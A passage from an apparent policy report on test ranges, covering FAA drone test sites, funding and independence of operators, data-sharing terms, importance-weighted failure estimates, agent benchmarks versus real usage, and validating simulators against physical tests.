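New Mexico joined only in late 2016. Part of the fall in flights elsewhere came from a change in the law that August, which let people with a remote pilot certificate fly small drones in many places without asking the FAA first. They no longer needed a test site for simple trials. The records also leave out many flights that the sites made under the new rule. Some site staff and customers told GAO that flights fell because the research had become more complex, which is plausible but can't be confirmed from the flight count.

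The FAA said the sites were meant partly to gather data for its decisions on letting drones into shared airspace. The sites recorded each flight's length, any accident, and whether the drone went beyond the operator's sight. In 2016 the FAA intended to analyse these records for trends and share the results, but more than three years later it still had no plan for the analysis. GAO suggested comparing accidents and lost radio links with the time of day and the type of drone, to see whether certain models or conditions carried more risk. The FAA already had the records for this comparison and mainly needed an analyst to do it.

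GAO found only a few cases where data from the sites had directly informed the FAA's work. One was a noise standard based on a research project at a test site, and even that standard didn't use the flight records. The FAA learned more by watching the sites fly small drones, which it had permitted them to do across most of the country. Seeing that they stayed safe made it confident enough to give other operators more freedom.

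#### Why the FAA published so little

FAA officials told GAO that they worried about revealing customers' trade secrets. Some customers didn't want anyone to know they had used a site. The officials also thought that a regulator shouldn't appear to advertise particular sites. The FAA compiled a yearly book linking the sites' research to its own plans, but kept it internal. Officials also did not intend to publish the final report on the programme that the FAA owed Congress.

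Despite these worries, 13 of the 18 customers said that public information about research at the sites was limited, and 11 wanted the FAA to publish more. GAO pointed out that the FAA could explain what kinds of research the sites did, and why, without exposing anyone's design.

The lack of funding caused a harder problem. The FAA could require safety and operating data as a condition of permission to fly, but officials said the law stopped them from directing research or obtaining research data without paying for it. By designating sites without funding them, the government saved money but gave up much of its claim to the results.

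#### The two recommendations

GAO recommended that the FAA write a plan for analysing the data, including whether to ask for more, and that it tell the public more about how the sites contribute to the FAA's work. The FAA agreed with the recommendation about informing the public. It partly agreed with the one about the plan, objecting that it couldn't demand private customers' data. GAO then limited that recommendation to data the FAA had authority to request.

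The FAA carried out both GAO recommendations in 2020. It issued an analysis plan that September and added descriptions of the sites' research to its website, and GAO closed the recommendations as implemented. Their closure does not show that the analysis changed any rule.

Later reviews suggest that the underlying problem continued. The National Academy of Public Administration's *FAA UAS and AAM Integration* (2025), ordered by Congress, advised the FAA to write data sharing into its agreements with research partners and to explain how it would use the data. It also advised the FAA to ask Congress for baseline funding for the test sites, eleven years after they opened. McNabb's *FAA Makes Significant BVLOS Progress, But Critical Gaps Remain* (2025) describes a government audit of two related drone programmes, which found that the FAA still didn't combine data from all its offices and that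 the data were of limited use for making rules. The audit shows that the FAA had the same difficulty there, but it doesn't prove that the 2020 plan failed, because those programmes are separate from the test sites.

### Whether the public should pay

The economic case for public money starts with the days when the range would otherwise be empty. An extra booking on such a day might cost the harbour town's range £1,000 in fuel and overtime. A start-up that expects to gain £3,000 from the test would pay £1,000 but not the full price of £7,000, so at full price the test doesn't happen. If the public covers the yearly costs, the range can charge close to £1,000. This argument works only while there are empty days. Once the range is full, each cheap booking displaces another customer, and the town needs a fair way to choose between them.

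Public money can also fund tests whose results no single customer would pay to share. If spray blinds a common type of camera, every boatbuilder would benefit from knowing, but the firm that discovers it has little reason to tell its rivals. An operator with a public budget also depends less on customers' fees, so it can report results they dislike, which makes its verdicts easier to trust.

Some evidence suggests that small or inexperienced users benefit. Eleven of the 18 drone customers told GAO that a site had significantly advanced their research, and nine valued the immediate access to tools. An insurance company spent over a year running dozens of experiments with the Virginia site, including tests of what happens when a drone loses power above a house. In November 2018 the FAA let the company inspect claims by drone in sparsely populated areas nationwide, over people and out of the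 operator's sight. However, GAO found some of the drone customers through the sites' own recommendations, so they may have been happier than most.

The case against starts with low use. In 2018 the seven drone sites averaged about 400 recorded flights each, or roughly one a day. A flight count can also overstate what a programme has achieved. In one of the programmes that McNabb describes, participants made more than 44,000 flights beyond the operator's sight, but only about 2% without a human observer to watch the airspace. The industry needed to fly without observers to make such flights affordable. Two participants accounted for 95% of the flights.

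A range can also become obsolete while its equipment still works. The drone sites lost much of their simple work when the rules changed. An agent range could become obsolete faster, because a new model may solve within months the tasks that the range's builders spent a year writing. Large developers may not need the range at all. Waymo leased its own track, and anyone who wants to test a purchasing agent can download ERP-Bench for free or buy a commercial simulation.

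Politics influences where ranges go. OK Energy Today's *Sen. Mullin Helped Choctaw Nation Land FAA Drone Test Site* (2026) credits an amendment by an Oklahoma senator with making the Choctaw Nation's new drone site possible. Legislation also led to the New Mexico site in 2016. Sites that get political help can still be useful. By 2018 New Mexico was handling twice as many flights as Nevada, which had won its place in the original competition.

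On this evidence, public money is easiest to justify for things developers can't or won't supply themselves, such as independent ground truth, access for small firms, and findings that competitors can use. It is harder to justify for another empty track or mock company. A funder unsure about demand could start by giving developers vouchers for existing ranges, much as the American matching funds do. Vouchers show which sites developers choose, but they won't keep a good range open through a year with few bookings.

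### When developers' fees pay the operator

Suppose the harbour town's range charges £5,000 a day and sells 100 days, which just covers its running costs. One workboat firm books 30 of those days, which brings in £150,000, or 30% of the income. If the range fails the firm's boat in a test and the firm leaves, the range has to sell those 30 days to other customers or lose staff.

The harbour master relies on the verdict, but the firm being tested pays for it, and this can affect the result even if nobody falsifies a record. The staff might schedule the crossing for a calm morning, discard a near miss because the launch was a few seconds late, or let the firm repeat a failed run after "a small adjustment". Each decision is easy to defend, but together they can turn a fail into a pass.

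The American drone sites faced this kind of pressure. Most told GAO that finding enough money to attract customers was still a major challenge. The sites also helped those customers write safety cases. However, the FAA decided whether to approve each operation, so a site that was too lenient with a customer still had to convince the FAA. This separation is worth copying, with the operator helping the developer and recording what happens, while someone who receives no fee from the developer chooses the scenarios and gives the verdict.

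An AI competition used a similar split. Gray Swan's *UK AISI Agent Red-Teaming Challenge* offered $171,800 to people who could make AI agents misbehave. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Britain's AI Security Institute helped pay for the prizes. Competitors didn't know which models they were attacking. Experts from the British and American government institutes judged the attacks, which makes the developers' funding less worrying than if the developers had chosen the judges.

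Replacing fees with a public contract removes one conflict of interest but can create another. ARIA may pay its contractor extra for usage and other measures of success. A usage bonus rewards the contractor for attracting entrants, so a hard challenge that embarrasses most of them could cost it money. ARIA controls the choice of challenges, which limits the contractor's temptation to favor easy ones, but ARIA also has an interest in good results. It plans a safety committee that can give independent opinions on matters such as rule changes. Outsiders would have more reason to trust those opinions if the committee could publish them without ARIA's approval.

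### Who gets the data and the code

Ranges differ greatly in what they let outsiders see.

| Range or test | What stays private | What outsiders get |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AVERI's test of Gemini | The questions, the score and the report to Google | Confirmation that the test took place |
| US drone sites in 2020 | Customers' research data and some customers' names | Safety data for the FAA and general descriptions for the public |
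| NIST's AITE | The test data | Scores with their uncertainty |
| Scaling Trust Arena, as planned | The competitors' own code | Results, transcripts and the Arena's code |

Confidentiality attracts developers, but if they can choose which reports to release, they will tend to release the favourable ones. A reasonable compromise would be for the range to publish the version tested, the conditions, the number of runs and the verdict within three months of any session that a developer uses as evidence. It could release the full tracks after a year and never release the developer's designs. For sessions used only for development, it might publish just yearly totals and general lessons, such as the finding about spray and cameras.

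ARIA has not set a date for publishing the Arena's transcripts. If one session's transcript shows how a purchasing agent decides when to walk away from a deal, a rival could use it to beat that agent in the next session. ARIA wants its contractor to stop people from stealing other competitors' strategies, and early publication would undermine that. A fixed date after the end of each season would protect the competitors and still let researchers plan.

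ARIA's starting position is that all the code the contractor writes for the Arena must carry an MIT or Apache 2 licence, which lets anyone copy, change and sell it. The contractor keeps ownership of tools it already had, and ARIA gets the rights it needs to run the Arena with them. This is fair to the contractor, but if the open scoring program only works with the contractor's private database, a university couldn't reproduce the score, even though it could read the code. The contract should list every private tool the open code depends on and include a way for outsiders to replace each one.

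ARIA also offered to consider sharing liability for harm caused by attackers' code during the challenges. Without a term like this, a small company might refuse to run a site that invites attacks, or buy expensive insurance and pass on the cost.

### Terms a funder should write down

A funder can settle most of these problems in the first agreement, while the operator still wants the money. At a minimum, the agreement should cover the following:

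1. **Purpose.** State how many days a year are for development testing and how many for evidence that outsiders will rely on.
2. **Costs.** Budget separately for building, running and replacing the range, and name who pays in the year after the grant ends.
3. **Access.** Publish who may apply, the prices and discounts, and how staff choose between two customers who want the same day. Cap the share of days that any one customer can take.
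4. **Independence.** Make the operator declare its owners, its largest customers and any advice it has given them. Customers pay the same fee whether they pass or fail, and someone outside the operator gives any verdict meant for a regulator or buyer.
5. **Data.** List what staff record in every session, what the funder may see and what the public gets, with a date for each release. Pay for an analyst from the first year.
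6. **Ownership.** Say who owns the equipment, records and code, which licence applies, and who is liable if a test causes harm.
7. **Use.** Count days of testing, paying customers and customers who return, and define each before opening. Publish the figures every year, including bad years.
8. **Closure.** Set a level of use below which the funder reviews the range. If it closes, customers get six months' notice and copies of their data, and a named public body takes over the equipment and archive.

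## Making the test conditions representative

A range with steady funding and fair terms can still give misleading results, because its staff choose the days, encounters and tasks that each system faces. If the harbour town hires its launch crew only on weekday mornings, the workboat could pass hundreds of crossing tests and still fail on a summer Saturday, when the harbour is full of dinghies. The staff can copy the mix of conditions in deployment, or stage more of the difficult ones and correct for that when analysing the results. Both methods require an estimate of how often each condition occurs in deployment.

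### Describing and sampling the operating conditions

Making test conditions representative starts with listing the factors that could change the outcome. *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2023) cites a model that sorts the factors for road vehicles into six layers: the shape of the road, its signs and rules, temporary changes such as roadworks, moving objects, weather and other surroundings, and digital information. Most of these layers have an equivalent in a harbour.

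For the workboat, three wave heights, four kinds of encounter, three types of vessel, and the presence or absence of glare, rain and other traffic nearby make 288 combinations. Three hundred runs would test each combination about once, so the staff need to know which ones are common.

Counting combinations of factors directly in a year of radar recordings is safer than multiplying their separate frequencies, because the factors are often linked. If dinghies account for 20% of encounters and waves exceed 60 centimetres 10% of the time, multiplying gives an estimate of 2% for encounters with a dinghy in rough water. The true figure could be a tenth of that, because most dinghy sailors stay ashore on rough days. Records from ships' transponders are easier to get than radar recordings, but many small boats don't carry a transponder.

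The staff can then group the combinations and decide how many runs to give each group. Invented results for the workboat might look like this:

| Encounter | Share of real encounters | Runs | Failures | Contribution to overall failure rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One vessel, calm water | 70% | 50 | 0 | 0% |
| One vessel, choppy water | 20% | 100 | 2 | 0.4% |
| Several vessels, calm water | 8% | 100 | 5 | 0.4% |
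| Several vessels, choppy water | 2% | 50 | 10 | 0.4% |
| **Total** | **100%** | **300** | **17** | **1.2%** |

Each contribution is the group's failure rate multiplied by its share of real encounters. The boat failed 5.7% of its runs, but its estimated failure rate in the harbour is 1.2%, because the staff staged difficult encounters far more often than the boat would normally meet them.

The estimate for calm, single-vessel encounters, the row without failures, is the least certain. By the 3/n rule, fifty clean runs are compatible with a failure rate of nearly 6%, and since these encounters make up 70% of the total, they could add about 4 percentage points to the overall failure rate. With 300 clean runs, that would fall to 0.7 points. Skipping these runs because they are boring would leave the largest gap in the evidence.

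Finally, the staff should record which conditions they left out and how common those are. Suppose the table omits fog and race days, which account for 5% of encounters in the harbour. The 1.2% figure then applies only to the other 95%, and the test can't rule out an overall failure rate of about 6%, because the boat could fail in every omitted encounter. The firm can exclude fog from the operating conditions, but then somebody has to keep the boat in port when fog comes in.

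Published coverage figures need the same scrutiny. In an October 2026 update to the Mcity assessment, Liu and colleagues report that its 14 situations represent crash types that made up 63.3% of all crashes in the surrounding county in 2021. That figure overstates how much of the danger the tests cover, because it includes crashes at any hour and in any weather, while the tests were run for city streets with a 30 mph limit, in daytime and in sunny or cloudy weather.

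### Ordinary conditions or staged danger

Ordinary conditions are representative by definition, but they seldom produce a failure to study. Staging hard cases solves that problem but makes failures far more frequent than they would be in deployment. A test of only hard cases can also miss faults in routine behaviour. Liu and colleagues cite a study in which over 90% of crashes involving automated cars happened without unusual road conditions or dangerous behaviour beforehand.

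Ordinary conditions can produce most crashes and still be safer per kilometre, because most driving takes place in them. If 98% of driving takes place in ordinary conditions and produces 90% of the crashes, the remaining 2% produces 10% of the crashes and is more than five times as dangerous per kilometre. Range operators therefore have reason to test both kinds of conditions, and they can combine the results if they know how common each kind is.

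### Importance weighting, worked through

Importance weighting, the correction behind Mcity's simulated crash rates, also works for hazards that the staff stage on a track. Suppose a dangerous cut-in occurs once per 100,000 kilometres of normal driving. The range stages 1,000 of them, and the vehicle fails 10. The implied failure rate is

(1 / 100,000 km) × (10 / 1,000) = 1 failure per 10 million km.

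A car would have to drive 100 million kilometres in ordinary traffic to meet 1,000 such cut-ins, while the range can stage that many in a few weeks.

The estimate also depends on the exposure figure, which is how often the hazard occurs in normal driving. If dangerous cut-ins happen three times as often as assumed, the vehicle fails once per 3.3 million kilometres. If they happen a third as often, it fails once per 30 million. Chance variation in 10 failures out of 1,000 staged cut-ins gives a 95% range of about one failure per 5.5 million to one per 21 million kilometres. Staging 10,000 cut-ins would narrow that range considerably, but it wouldn't correct an error in the exposure figure.

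An estimate of how often a dangerous event occurs could well be wrong by a factor of three. Four dangerous cut-ins in 400,000 kilometres of recorded driving give a rate of one per 100,000 kilometres, but a count that small is compatible with anything from one per 39,000 to one per 370,000. The rate will also differ between a motorway at rush hour and a country road.

Leaving a hazard off the list can cause a larger error in the estimated failure rate. Suppose children run out from behind parked vans once per 500,000 kilometres and the vehicle hits one in five. That adds one failure per 2.5 million kilometres, which raises the true rate to one per 2 million, five times the one per 10 million that the range reported. The weights can't correct this because the range never staged the hazard and has no failures from it to weight.

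The staged cut-ins must also match real ones in severity, or the testers must correct for the difference. Suppose 10% of real dangerous cut-ins are severe, but 500 of the 1,000 staged ones were, and all 10 failures came from those 500. Each severe run then gets a weight of 0.10/0.50, or 0.2, so the 10 failures count as 2 and the estimate becomes one failure per 50 million kilometres.

These calculations suggest that the range should publish the number of staged runs, the number of failures, and the exposure figure with its source alongside the final rate. Anyone with better traffic data can then recalculate the rate without repeating the test.

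### The Michigan study and what followed

Choosing hazards by hand works for cut-ins, but in dense traffic a crash may depend on what several cars do over many seconds. Feng and colleagues, whose study appeared in *Nature*, trained the simulated traffic itself to produce dangerous encounters. The method works like this:

1. They used recorded driving to build simulated traffic in which each car has a natural probability for every action. The choices, made ten times a second, are 31 levels of braking or acceleration and a lane change to either side.
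2. At each moment, a program estimates whether a crash could follow shortly. If not, all the cars continue to behave naturally.
3. If a crash is possible, a neural network sets the probability that the most threatening car makes a dangerous move. The other cars still behave naturally.
4. The network learns only from these critical moments. In one demonstration, the researchers discarded 99.3% of the time steps. A network trained on all the steps failed to learn the task.
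5. Each crash gets a weight, as in Mcity's simulated laps: the ratio of natural to test probability, multiplied over every step of the run.

The researchers rewarded the network for making the weighted estimate less variable, so that fewer runs would give a reliable answer, rather than simply for causing crashes. In a version where the training broke the link between the reward and the estimate's variability, the number of crashes rose but the estimated crash rate was too low. The number of crashes a range's simulator produces is therefore little evidence of the quality of its estimates, even if the range advertises it.

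In the basic experiment, a simulated car drove 400 metres along a two-lane highway. It crashed in about one run in 6 million among natural traffic and one in 310 among the trained traffic. Weighting the crashes brought the two estimates of the crash rate into agreement, within the experiment's precision. Reducing the margin of error to 30% of the crash rate took 190 million runs with natural traffic and 91,000 with the trained traffic, about 2,100 times fewer. The number of runs fell by a smaller factor than the 20,000-fold increase in crashes because the crashes had unequal weights, and a few heavily weighted crashes can dominate an average.

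The largest speed-ups came from tests on real tracks, where a Lincoln drove among virtual cars. The method needed 156 runs at the American Center for Mobility and 117 at Mcity, compared with an estimated 25 million and 21 million in natural traffic. These results account for the upper end of the claim that the method is 1,000 to 100,000 times faster. That figure is based on the number of runs and excludes the work of collecting the traffic data and training the network.

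Feng and colleagues mainly covered two of the six layers, moving objects and the shape of the road. Their model left out snow and roadworks, so the result gives no information about either. Their weighted estimate is also correct only if the trained traffic can still produce every kind of crash that natural traffic could.

*TeraSim* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2025) later filled some of these gaps with an open-source traffic simulator that adds roadworks, pedestrians and cyclists. Each moving hazard has a trigger, a behaviour and a probability. For example, a rear-end hazard might become possible when a driver is within 20 metres of a car ahead that is at least 5 metres a second slower. This helps a shared range because outsiders can look up each hazard's assumed probability and dispute it. *TeraSim-World* (2025) extends the approach to other places, starting from a road map and the expected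 amount of traffic.

Both tools use crash statistics to set how often hazards occur, but the same statistics can fit different hazard rates. Suppose human drivers crash in 1% of dangerous cut-ins and meet one every 100,000 kilometres. The crash records would look the same if they crashed in 0.5% and met one every 50,000 kilometres. But an automated car that fails in 1% of cut-ins would have twice the estimated failure rate per kilometre in the second case. Near misses must also be counted to tell which case is right.

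In 2026, Liu and colleagues used TeraSim for the simulated laps of Mcity, which took about 936 hours of computing. The driving program they tested crashed so often that its crashes would have shown up fairly soon in plain simulated driving too. The laps were therefore a weak test of how much TeraSim speeds up finding crashes, which matters most for cars that are nearly as safe as human drivers.

Traffic recordings, like the finding about spray and cameras, would help every developer, so they are a good use of public money. Lynch (2023), in *Nature Publication on simulated vehicles that reduce cost and time*, describes intersections where sensors record each road user's type, speed and direction. Lynch reports that a federal transport centre and the National Science Foundation funded the study.

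### How physical ranges differ from deployment

Sea ranges tend to have light traffic and sheltered water, so the vessels being tested seldom meet several others at once, and large waves seldom hide a dinghy from their radar. These conditions make the results look better than they should. Staff can hire more boats to add traffic, but a claim about performance in rough water requires tests at a more exposed site.

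On the road, it is harder to predict whether a test will make the car look better or worse than it is. Many tracks have cleaner markings than a worn city street, which favours the car. Mcity uses faded lines to reduce this gap. A dummy child crosses as programmed, whereas a real child might run back into the car's path, and an adult might step out of the way of a car that brakes late. Staged drivers also behave more simply than real ones. In Liu and colleagues' cut-ins, the other car changes lanes at a constant speed along a smooth curve, which leaves out drivers who hesitate or change their minds halfway.

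Drone ranges often have little other air traffic because a regulator has cleared the airspace, but on days when it is open, they can still measure how often other aircraft cross the route. If a range's radar detects one light aircraft crossing every 200 hours, staff can use that rate to weight the encounters they stage elsewhere.

### What could replace traffic data for AI agents

For a purchasing agent, the closest equivalent to roadside sensor data is probably a year of order records from the firms that might use it. These would show how often suppliers deliver late, customers cancel or two people request the same part. The range could then stage rare cases more often than they occur and weight the results to correct for this, as it would for cut-ins in vehicle tests.

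Order records show what employees bought, which may differ from what they would delegate to an agent. They also give no stable frequency for attacks. If one invoice in 10,000 was fraudulent last year and the agent pays 1% of fraudulent invoices, the expected rate is one loss per million invoices. But criminals who discover the weakness will send more fraudulent invoices. Testers should therefore report resistance to attack separately and leave it out of the weighted average.

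Another possible source is data on the tools that agents use. *How are AI agents used?* (2026) tracks 177,000 tools published for agents through MCP, the protocol that connects models to tools, and sorts them by task and by how much is at stake. The data covers many companies and can show changes over time. Download counts are only a rough measure of exposure, though, because one firm may never use a payment tool it downloads while another runs it a thousand times a day.

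#### Benchmarks compared with logs of real use

Coding agents have the best records of real use so far, because their makers can log what programmers ask. *Coding-Agent Benchmarks Should Match Their Users' Task Flows* (Slinko, Golubev and Titov, 2026) compares 4,782 sessions from programmers using JetBrains software with SWE-Bench Pro, a test built from reported issues in software projects. New features and bug fixes make up 93.8% of the benchmark's tasks but under half of the programmers' messages. Programmers also asked agents to explain code, plan changes, review work and run commands, and they often switched between these tasks within a session.

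The researchers then divided 700 of the benchmark's tasks into several messages each, so that the agent learned the requirements gradually. This roughly doubled the cost but did not consistently change the success rate. A buyer relying on the original benchmark would therefore have underestimated the cost, but perhaps not misjudged the success rate. When Slinko and colleagues applied the same analysis to three public collections of sessions, each had a different mix. They conclude that no single mix is realistic for everyone and that developers should state which users their benchmark represents.

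In *RealClawBench*, Lv, Li and colleagues (2026) compared the tasks in several benchmarks with 76,155 sessions in which employees of one organisation used OpenClaw, an agent that works with files and commands on a computer. They measured the mismatch as total variation distance, the smallest share of a benchmark's tasks that would have to change category to match the real mix. It was 80% for SWE-bench, an earlier benchmark related to SWE-Bench Pro, 97% for Terminal-Bench 2.0, and 100% for WebArena and OSWorld, which test the use of websites and desktop software. The 100% figure means only that these two benchmarks share no task categories with this organisation's work, and another organisation might use agents mostly on websites.

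Lv and colleagues' own benchmark had a distance of 27%, partly because they deliberately included extra examples of rare tasks. To correct for this, they weight the pass rate in each category by that category's share of real sessions. The weights matter more for some models than for others. Claude Opus 4.7 passed between 59% and 70% of tasks in every category, so no set of weights could change its score much. Gemma 4 31B passed 56% of tasks that involved querying data or code but only 25% of those that involved creating files, so its average of 46% would greatly overstate its performance for someone who mainly wanted to create files.

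Few logged sessions become usable tests. *SWE-Together* (2026), which rebuilt 109 coding tasks from real conversations, explains that a raw session may lack a clear goal, a copy of the starting files or a checkable outcome. Lv and colleagues produced 281 tasks, about one for every 270 sessions. Their selection kept the mix of task types, conversation lengths and tool use close to the original. But tasks that depended on passwords, private services or a screen were more likely to drop out, and the researchers removed any that required a judgment of taste. An agent range should publish how many sessions it excluded for each reason, much as the harbour staff would record the lack of fog.

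A later set of 11,638 sessions had a similar mix, which is some evidence that the mix is stable over time. But both sets came from the same organisation, and people may delegate different work as agents improve.

#### Benchmarks compared with human work

There are no logs for jobs that agents don't yet do, so researchers have used employment statistics. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues, 2026) matched the 72,342 tasks in 43 benchmarks to American occupations. The tasks are concentrated in computing and mathematics, which account for 7.6% of employment. Management accounts for 1.4% of the benchmark examples and legal work for 0.3%, although 88% of management work and 70% of legal work is digital. Wang and colleagues suggest that benchmark builders favour work that is easy to describe and check.

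Employment is an imperfect measure of an agent's exposure, because a manager may work 40 hours a week without doing a single task that the firm would hand over to an agent. O*NET, the American government's occupational database, offers a closer measure. According to *Future of Work with AI Agents* (2025), it records how often workers do each task, on a seven-step scale from yearly or less to hourly or more. A range could use these frequencies to give a daily stock check more weight than a monthly report.

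That study kept only tasks that workers do more than once a month, which left 2,131 tasks in 287 occupations. This suits a study of everyday work but would exclude closing the annual accounts, where one mistake could cost more than a year of small errors. A range could keep such tasks and report them separately. *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (2025) reduces the number of tests instead by choosing tasks that represent skills shared by many occupations. This saves money, if an agent that is good at a skill in one job is also good at it in another.

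#### The mix of users

Even when a test's tasks are representative, its simulated users may not be. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compares 451 people with 31 language models playing the customers in 165 tasks from τ-bench, the customer-service test. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people and in up to 77.8% with simulated customers. People sent short messages 29% of the time, compared with 1% for GPT-4o, and were polite in 15% of messages, compared with 49% for GPT-4o. They also gave less information at the start, so the agent had to ask for it.

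The people in the tests also need to be representative. *Lost in Simulation* compared customers simulated by language models with human participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, and found that the simulations were least accurate for speakers of Indian English and African American Vernacular English. A firm that sells to Indian manufacturers would need Indian testers to know how its agent performs with those customers.

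Hiring people for every run would be expensive. Zhou and colleagues recommend using simulated customers for broad comparisons, then having people repeat a smaller set that includes easy and hard tasks from each area. For the purchasing agent, employees from 30 firms could each make ten requests in their own words. If the agent does much worse with them than with the simulated staff, the range should report its score with the employees as the main result.

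## Checking the simulator against physical tests

Even a well-chosen mix of conditions takes too long to test on the water. The workboat's 288 combinations of conditions, at 50 runs each, come to 14,400 encounters. If the staff can stage 20 a day, that takes 720 days and, at £7,000 a day, about £5 million. A simulator can run them all in a few nights, with no risk of injury. *The Challenges of Building Trust in Autonomous Navigation Systems* (Vasanthan, van de Merwe and colleagues, 2025) reports that testing ship navigation systems in real life may be infeasible because of its complexity and cost.

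A simulator is built from assumptions about waves, radar, steering and other people, and some of them will be wrong. Engineers call the difference between a simulated run and the matching real one the reality gap. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl et al., 2026) reviews 235 studies of this gap and describes two errors it causes. A simulator that is gentler than reality hides failures and creates false confidence. A simulator can also raise false alarms by producing failures that wouldn't happen in reality, and engineers then spend weeks on a problem caused by the simulator's waves rather than the boat.

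### Validating a simulator step by step

To find out how often each error happens, the staff run the same scenarios in both settings. For the workboat, that could work like this:

1. Choose scenarios that cover the operating conditions, with extra ones that the boat only just passes, because a small error can change the verdict there. Set a third of them aside for a final check.
2. Run each scenario several times on the water, then in the simulator with the same version of the boat's software. Give the simulator the measured wind, waves and launch track, so that a launch that ran ten seconds late is late in both.
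3. Before comparing anything, set a tolerance, which is the largest error that would still leave the simulator useful for the claim.
4. Compare the tracks and the verdicts.
5. Write down the conditions in which the simulator stayed within the tolerance, and trust it only there.

A common way to compare two tracks is the Fréchet distance. If one person walked along each track, free to vary their speed but never go backwards, the Fréchet distance would be the length of the shortest rope that could connect them for the whole walk. Verdicts need a separate comparison because nearly identical tracks can produce different results. For example, if the boat must clear the launch by at least 150 metres, it passes with 152 metres in the simulator but fails with 148 on the water.

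The tolerance depends on the claim being tested. Suppose the simulated gap is within 20 metres of the real one in nearly all the paired runs. If the pass mark is 150 metres, staff could accept a simulated gap above 170 metres as a pass and one below 130 as a fail, and repeat anything in between on the water. The same simulator would be useless for testing whether the boat can dock with half a metre to spare. Similarly, *In the Driver's Seat* (2026) reports that professional testers of automated driving said a simulator adequate for testing planning may be unsuitable for testing perception.

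Artificial conditions on a physical range need checking too. *From Nominal Intensity to Equivalent Rainfall* (2026) argues that the stated rainfall rate is not enough to judge a rain test. Testers should also compare the artificial rain with real rain, and what the sensors detect through each.

A cheaper check is to use a second simulator. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) treats a failure as a true defect only if it occurs in three different simulators. This should remove many false alarms, but it doesn't prevent false confidence, because if all three simulators give the radar a perfect view, they will all miss the same failures.

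### Reading the table of verdicts

Suppose the staff run 200 encounters both ways and get these invented results:

| | Passed on the water | Failed on the water | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Passed in the simulator** | 171 | 9 | 180 |
| **Failed in the simulator** | 8 | 12 | 20 |
| **Total** | 179 | 21 | 200 |

The simulator caught only 12 of the 21 real failures. This is more informative than the overall agreement rate of 91.5% (183 encounters), because a simulator that passed everything would have agreed in 179 encounters, or 89.5%.

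The nine encounters in the top right, which the boat passed in simulation but failed on the water, matter most. A false alarm takes a day or two to resolve, because somebody investigates the failure, repeats the encounter on the water and finds that the boat copes. If the staff simulate 10,000 similar encounters and 9,000 pass, about 450 of those would fail on the water. Because nobody investigates a pass, these failures may go unnoticed until the boat endangers someone, such as a dinghy sailor.

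Teams often take only the simulated failures to the physical range, because they expect to learn something from those. These tests show which failures were false alarms, but not how often the simulator passes an encounter that would fail physically. Measuring that requires spending some of the physical test days on encounters that the simulator passed. By the 3/n rule, it takes 300 such encounters without a failure to show, at 95% confidence, that fewer than 1% of simulated passes are wrong.

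The staff can also miss fewer failures by accepting more false alarms. Suppose they require a simulated gap of 170 metres instead of 150, and the simulator now fails six of the nine encounters it had wrongly passed, along with 24 good passes. It then catches 18 of the 21 failures, but 32 of the 50 failures it predicts are false alarms. A harbour master would probably accept that, but the staff would have to confirm the result on new encounters, because they chose 170 metres to suit these ones.

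Few researchers publish enough to fill in such a table. Of the 235 studies in the review by Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, only eight reported pass/fail or disengagement rates, and 80% released no code or data. The review calls for shared sets of paired runs with the full table of verdicts.

### From GoMentum to a model car

In *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), Fremont, Kim and colleagues made this comparison with a real car at the GoMentum track in California. The car ran Apollo, an open-source driving program, and had to handle a pedestrian who hesitated while crossing the road. The researchers varied details such as the pedestrian's timing to create 1,294 simulated cases, about 2% of which were unsafe. They took seven cases to the track, ranging from unsafe to comfortably safe, and ran them 23 times in total with a dummy as the pedestrian.

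| | Safe on the track | Unsafe on the track |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Safe in the simulator** | 14 | 1 |
| **Unsafe in the simulator** | 3 | 5 |

The simulator was clearly useful for finding danger. Five of the eight runs it had marked as unsafe were unsafe on the track, far more than the researchers could have expected from picking cases at random. The single run in the top right, which the simulator had marked as safe but which was unsafe on the track, is harder to interpret. The simulator marked 98% of all simulated cases as safe, so if 1 in 15 of those were really unsafe, they would account for more than four-fifths of all the unsafe cases. But one failure in 15 runs is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 0.2% to 32%, and the 23 runs were repeats of only seven cases.

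The real and simulated tracks had similar shapes but differed in details such as how close the car came to the pedestrian. Repeated simulations of the same case also varied a little, because the driving software doesn't behave exactly the same way each time. The track runs pointed to possible faults in how the software detected the pedestrian, predicted the crossing and planned its response. The software and the percentages are long out of date, but the method is still worth copying.

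*A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco, 2025) did more to separate the causes. It tested a small model car on indoor courses with obstacles, replacing the simulation with reality one part at a time. In the first setting, everything was simulated. In the second, the car was real, but its software received simulated sensor data. In the third, the software received real sensor data with virtual objects inserted. In the last, everything was real. Motion-capture cameras recorded the car's position to within a millimetre.

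The researchers tested two driving programs. One steers directly from camera images, and the other finds obstacles with a depth sensor and then plans a path. The table gives the number of failed runs.

| Program and course | All real | All simulated | Real car, simulated sensor data | Real car, virtual objects added |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Camera, easy | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
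| Camera, hard | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Camera, unfamiliar room | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | Not tested | 3 of 3 |
| Depth sensor, easy | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Depth sensor, hard | 4 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Depth sensor, unfamiliar room | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | Not tested | 0 of 3 |

The full simulation missed all seven real failures, produced five false alarms, and matched the physical tests only where no failures occurred. Adding virtual objects to real sensor data gave the correct number of failures in every row, and on the hard course the collisions happened at the same place as the real ones. The two failures with simulated sensor data did not match the locations of the real ones, so counting failures alone would have made that setting look more accurate than it was.

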